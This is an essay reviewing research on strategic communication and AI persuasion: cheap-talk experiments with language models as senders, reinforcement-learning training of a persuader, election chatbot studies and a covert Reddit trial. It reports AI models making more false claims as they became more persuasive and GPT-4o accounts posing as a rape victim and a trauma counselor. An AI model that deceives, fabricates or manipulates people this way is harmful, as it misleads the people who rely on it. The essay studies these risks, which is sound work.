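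This mistake makes a ban on lying more valuable to the receiver than the theory implies. With full commitment, the judge should get 70 of 100 verdicts right whether or not prosecutors can lie. But if 40% of prosecutors don't take their commitment into account, a ban raises her average to 82, because she gets all 100 verdicts right with those prosecutors. Without the ban, she learns nothing from them and still averages 70. The ban wouldn't help her against a sender that understood commitment perfectly.

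### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the engineer's role to eight language models. Each prompt stated the true value $\theta$, the bias and what the sender wanted, and asked for a single message. The researchers used five levels of bias, including zero, and 200 values of $\theta$ for each combination of model, bias and wording. They originally planned 12,000 calls to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added further tests and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. This brought the total to 39,569 calls.

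To measure how much the messages revealed, they divided the range of $\theta$ into 20 equal bins. Their score is 1 if a message identifies the right bin and 0 if it carries no information. It takes 4.3 bits of information to name one of 20 bins. With a bias of 0.12, the equilibrium message reveals only whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.26, which is worth about 0.8 bits, so the equilibrium score is 0.18. The models revealed far more:

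| Bias | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The information scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but always far more than they would in equilibrium.

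They tended to state the true value $\theta$ plus their own bias, like the engineer who thinks one step ahead. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of $\theta+0.01$. With no bias, they stated $\theta$ exactly.

The wording of the prompt made almost no difference to how much the models revealed. One version told the model to maximize its own payoff, another said that accurate and honest communication was important, and a third was neutral. The 99.5% covers all three versions, so the request for honesty can't have stopped the models from adding the bias. Their figures weren't necessarily lies, though, because the prompt didn't specify what the message should be about, and "0.54" could be a recommended action rather than a claim about $\theta$.

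Whether this behavior is safe for the receiver depends on whether she corrects for the sender's bias. The statistical program that played the receiver had learned to subtract the bias, but a town that took the engineer's figure at face value would build exactly the wall the engineer wants.

### Can the models compute the equilibrium?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models could have been vaguer by telling them that the equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and how many there are. The models still had to supply the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

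The boundary formula is standard, so the models may have reproduced it from training data instead of deriving it. To test this, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did this in more than 2% of messages. GPT-5.5 usually replied with a bare label such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5's earlier success could therefore reflect either real calculation or filling in a pattern for whatever number it was given.

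The original scoring program missed all of this. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This method works when every message is a plain figure, but the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals exactly in 80% of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals and gave it an information score of 0.17. The researchers corrected the program to treat intervals, labels and plain figures separately, and the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. They also checked the text of each message against the correct intervals without using a fitted program.

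The hint about the equilibrium raised the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The receiver program corrects for any average inflation, so the sender's loss can't fall below $b^2$. Full revelation achieves that minimum, while the equilibrium intervals give the sender a larger loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can be strategically vague but show no tendency to be, and that their experiment can't establish what the models would do if vagueness benefited the sender.

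### Talk over many rounds

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses a persuasion game that lasts 20 rounds. In each round, a seller learns whether a product is good and sends a message, and a buyer decides whether to purchase at a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale, so in a single round only babbling is an equilibrium. Over 20 rounds, however, the buyer can take the seller's record into account, so the seller has a reputation to protect. People played the buyer without knowing that the seller was a language model. The data include 3,180 human decisions.

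Shapira and colleagues tested how well other language models could predict those decisions. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with aligned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to give answers people approve of. In the persuasion game, the base model predicted the buyers better in 32 of 36 comparisons. The aligned model did better in the first round, by 30 to 23, but the base model was ahead from the second round on, by 31 to 8.

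The researchers think aligned models predict that people will behave as a textbook or a polite observer would recommend, while real people retaliate and react to what has happened to them. If so, an aligned model is a poor substitute for a human receiver in a long exchange. A developer might predict users' reactions better with a base model, so a chatbot's errors in predicting people don't limit how well AI can predict them.

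In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of small open-weight models play four repeated games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each model sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. These messages were about the models' intentions, since both models already knew the payoffs and there was no hidden state.

The models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both chose the cooperative action by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose too.

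Much of this effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which behaved strangely without messages. Qwen switched its action every round in 91.5% of its runs without messages, even in games where sticking with the cooperative action would have given both sides higher payoffs. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen but by only 8 for Falcon. The results show that messages with no direct effect on payoffs can strongly affect what language models do, but they are weaker evidence that the models understood when a promise was credible.

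### Training a model to persuade

The models in the flood wall experiment had no training in that game. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, studied the effect of rewarding a model for persuading. They took controversial claims from four collections of human arguments and had one language model argue for each claim to a second model, the receiver. The receiver rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

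Most senders had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B with one message but a larger effect over three rounds. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive, raised Llama's score by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 with one message and by 0.62 over three rounds.

Cheng and You base their framework on Bayesian persuasion, but a correct Bayesian would probably have moved less than their receiver did. Suppose a receiver's opinion rises in seven even steps as her belief rises. A sender who chooses evidence that brings her belief exactly to the next step, as the prosecutor does with the judge's threshold, cannot gain a full point on average. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than that, so the receiver was probably too trusting or started out too skeptical of the claims. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which model was the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1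 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the receiver's opinion, not on whether the claim was true. Over three rounds, the small model's average gain against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Against Mistral-7B, which wasn't used in training, one version's gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so at least part of what the model learned worked on other receivers.

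He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had language models imitate commitment by describing it in words. In their example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that he calls bad cars good 80% of the time. Suppose she thinks there is a 45% chance that the car is good and will buy only if that chance is at least 50%. If he really lied at that rate, hearing "this car is good" would raise her estimate to just over 50%. But nothing binds him to that rate. If he calls every car good, she should stay at 45% and refuse.

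The models playing the receiver often accepted such offers. When the researchers gave the sender the priors and payoffs, messages that stated a policy and showed a calculation succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary persuasion. The receivers were close to accepting anyway, so a sender who could really commit might also have won most of these cases. But for DeepSeek-V3.1, the stated policy mattered less than the calculation. Removing the policy from its messages lowered its success rate from 98% to 95%, while removing the payoffs and the updated probability lowered it to 88%.

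Careful reasoning didn't protect the receivers either, because they were calculating with numbers the sender supplied. Those taught to use Bayes' rule accepted 89% of the time, and 97% when the prompt also told them to be very rational and calculate carefully. He and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research to compare the messages. Several said they hadn't checked the calculations in detail but that the numbers made the argument look reasonable. However, the volunteers were rating messages, not making decisions that affected them.

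Fine-tuning the tiny Qwen3-0.6B on about 1,700 successful messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 raised its success rate with this method from 51% to 95%. So even a small model can become more persuasive through an ordinary technique, at least when the receivers are other models. Given Shapira and colleagues' results, human receivers might react quite differently.

The openness that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found is therefore a disposition of the models they tested, which training could change. It tells us little about a sender that a developer has optimized to bring about a particular outcome. Suppose a town learns from today's models to subtract 0.04 from every figure. A system trained against that town would learn to add 0.08, and would get exactly its target wall. The town would lose only 0.0016, because that target is close to the town's own ideal. A judge has more to lose. If she trusts a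 prosecutor's system because earlier versions were honest, but it has since been trained to call everyone guilty, she will get 40 fewer verdicts right per 100 than if she had ignored it.

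## Do the measured effects of AI persuasion show that receivers fail to protect themselves?

In text conversations, language models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, at least when researchers pay people to take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 receivers. They registered their main analyses before collecting data.

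In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved people about 13 points toward the persuader's side. All the human groups did worse:

| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
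|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies themselves, and the best of them won £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations.

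The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information, not by being more likable.

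In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

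Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people divided a new £1 bonus. A Bayesian's belief changes only when she learns something new or forgets something. Participants may have heard the other side in the meantime or forgotten the facts, and the follow-up doesn't show which.

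### More claims, and more false ones

In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points, whereas knowing the judge's threshold clearly helped the prosecutor in the courtroom example.

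Many of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one method, researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one. For two open models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

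The loss was larger when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. If the counts were exactly 10 and 25, true claims per conversation rose from about 8 to about 15, and false ones from about 2 to about 10.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also trained models on transcripts of successful conversations, which made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and left them about as persuasive as before.

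### Experiments during elections

In a third set of experiments, a team including David Rand of Cornell University had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the US experiment randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris or one favoring Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. According to an AFP report in the newspaper Vanguard, chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents in those countries changed their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Rand told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political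 ad.

The researchers told these participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, but the warning didn't prevent the effect. Evidence mattered here too, since the effect fell by more than half when the chatbots couldn't use facts, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

### Could a rational receiver have moved this far?

A correct Bayesian also changes her mind when she learns new facts, so these shifts don't by themselves show that anyone was irrational. People who knew less about an issue should move further, and there is some evidence that they did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 points among those who knew more. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder 2026) argues that most persuasion works by showing people true evidence that an action is in their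 interest. If so, an AI that was superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides could be extremely persuasive and leave its users better off.

The averaging rule gives a stricter test. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether an AI argues for or against a policy, and the receiver knows this. If her initial probability that the policy is good is $b$, the chance that the AI is on the right side is

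$$\tfrac12\,b+\tfrac12\,(1-b)=\tfrac12.$$

If she also knows how well the AI can argue each side, this average must still be one half after the conversation. If her belief moves an average of 10 percentage points toward the AI's side, she has overestimated how much its arguments prove.

The election experiments resemble this test, and chatbots arguing for either side won support. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a chatbot supporting the measure raised support among skeptics by nearly 15 points, and one opposing it lowered support among proponents considerably. Credulous receivers would behave this way, but the figures are ratings rather than probabilities, and they cover only people who disagreed with the chatbot. If those people had been too sure of their views beforehand, even an honest, balanced source would have moved them in the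 same direction.

Participants may also not have known that the chatbot had been told to argue for one side, even if they knew it was an AI. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* notes of another set of experiments that people who know they are talking to an AI for a scientific study may think it is more neutral than they otherwise would. If receivers changed their views just as much after learning which side the researchers had told the AI to take, that would be much stronger evidence of credulity. Both Hackenburg projects varied the persuader and its methods but not what receivers knew about its aim.

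In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. This is worrying, but a Bayesian who can't check individual claims would also give true and false ones equal weight. She would protect herself by discounting every claim according to the usual accuracy of such sources, which was 81% in the 19-model project. The participants' mistake, if they made one, was to trust the average claim too much. They also couldn't discount the less accurate persuaders more heavily, because they couldn't tell which ones those were. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy may depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems.

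Opinion ratings can't show whether people made worse decisions, because most policy questions have no agreed answer. The donation experiment can't either, since someone who gave an extra 21 pence may have been glad to. Quiz questions do have right answers, and on these Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans, both when it was truthful and when it set out to deceive. But following a deceptive AI to a wrong answer isn't necessarily irrational, because the no-harm theorem is about averages. If half the participants get an honest AI and half a deceptive one, and they know these odds, listening has harmed them as a group only if they score worse overall than people who answered alone.

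A single experiment could combine these tests. Researchers could toss a coin to choose which answer the AI defends, tell half the participants about the coin, and pay everyone for correct answers. A control group would answer without the AI. If the informed participants earned at least as much as the control group and the uninformed ones earned less, ignorance of the sender's aim would be the problem. If the informed participants also earned less, knowing the aim wouldn't be enough to protect them, perhaps because they underestimated how well the AI could argue for a wrong answer. The researchers could test that explanation by first showing some participants the AI defending both answers to practice questions.

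### Is there any sign of this outside the laboratory?

So far, observers have found few signs that AI persuasion is changing public opinion or votes. Linch rates current systems between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense. He gives more weight to their apparently small influence on the world than to the experiments. *Don't Panic Yet*, an analysis of the 2023–2024 elections, argues that AI mattered much less than other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

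In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked at the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls had predicted. A few campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.

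The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversational AI because AI-generated ads don't converse with people, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without these ads. In the 19-model project, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model.

The text-message figure is more informative, but mainly about reach. If the chatbot had changed the vote of one in 25 people who replied, as in the US experiment, it would have changed the votes of about 7 in every 10,000 people the campaign targeted. No poll or election result could reveal an effect that small, so the lack of a detected effect doesn't show that people resisted the chatbot's arguments.

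Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention, since participants in an experiment have already agreed to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separated receiving a message from accepting it. According to Simon, they estimated that an AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If so, AI makes persuasion cheaper, but not nearly as cheap as the price of running a chatbot would suggest.

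The theory predicts that people will ignore many of these messages, because a voter has little reason to spend time on a campaign's cheap talk. The low reply rate fits this prediction, but it would also be low if voters ignored every text from a stranger, including useful ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer the same conversation to two similar groups of voters, one contacted by a campaign and the other by a nonpartisan group, and compare the reply rates. If the rates were equal, voters would be ignoring strangers in general rather than biased senders in particular.

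A covert trial on Reddit suggests that attention matters a great deal. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on a forum where people invite others to change their views. Linch reports that the AI's accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The readers had chosen to hear counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention. They also didn't know that they were reading replies from an AI that would lie about who it was, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have discounted its arguments if they had known.

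In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects people to trust models less if the models start spreading lies. But people would first have to discover the lies, and participants in the debater and canvasser experiments mostly failed to notice false claims during the conversation. A voter who acts on a false claim about a candidate may never learn that it was false.

Refusing to listen also doesn't protect people from a chatbot they have chosen to consult, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Campaigns have started trying to influence what these chatbots tell voters. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose race the chatbots didn't seem to recognize. He posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the site would list the race. This probably helped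 voters, but a campaign could use the same method to supply one-sided information. A voter who asked a chatbot about the race might then not know that the information came from the campaign.
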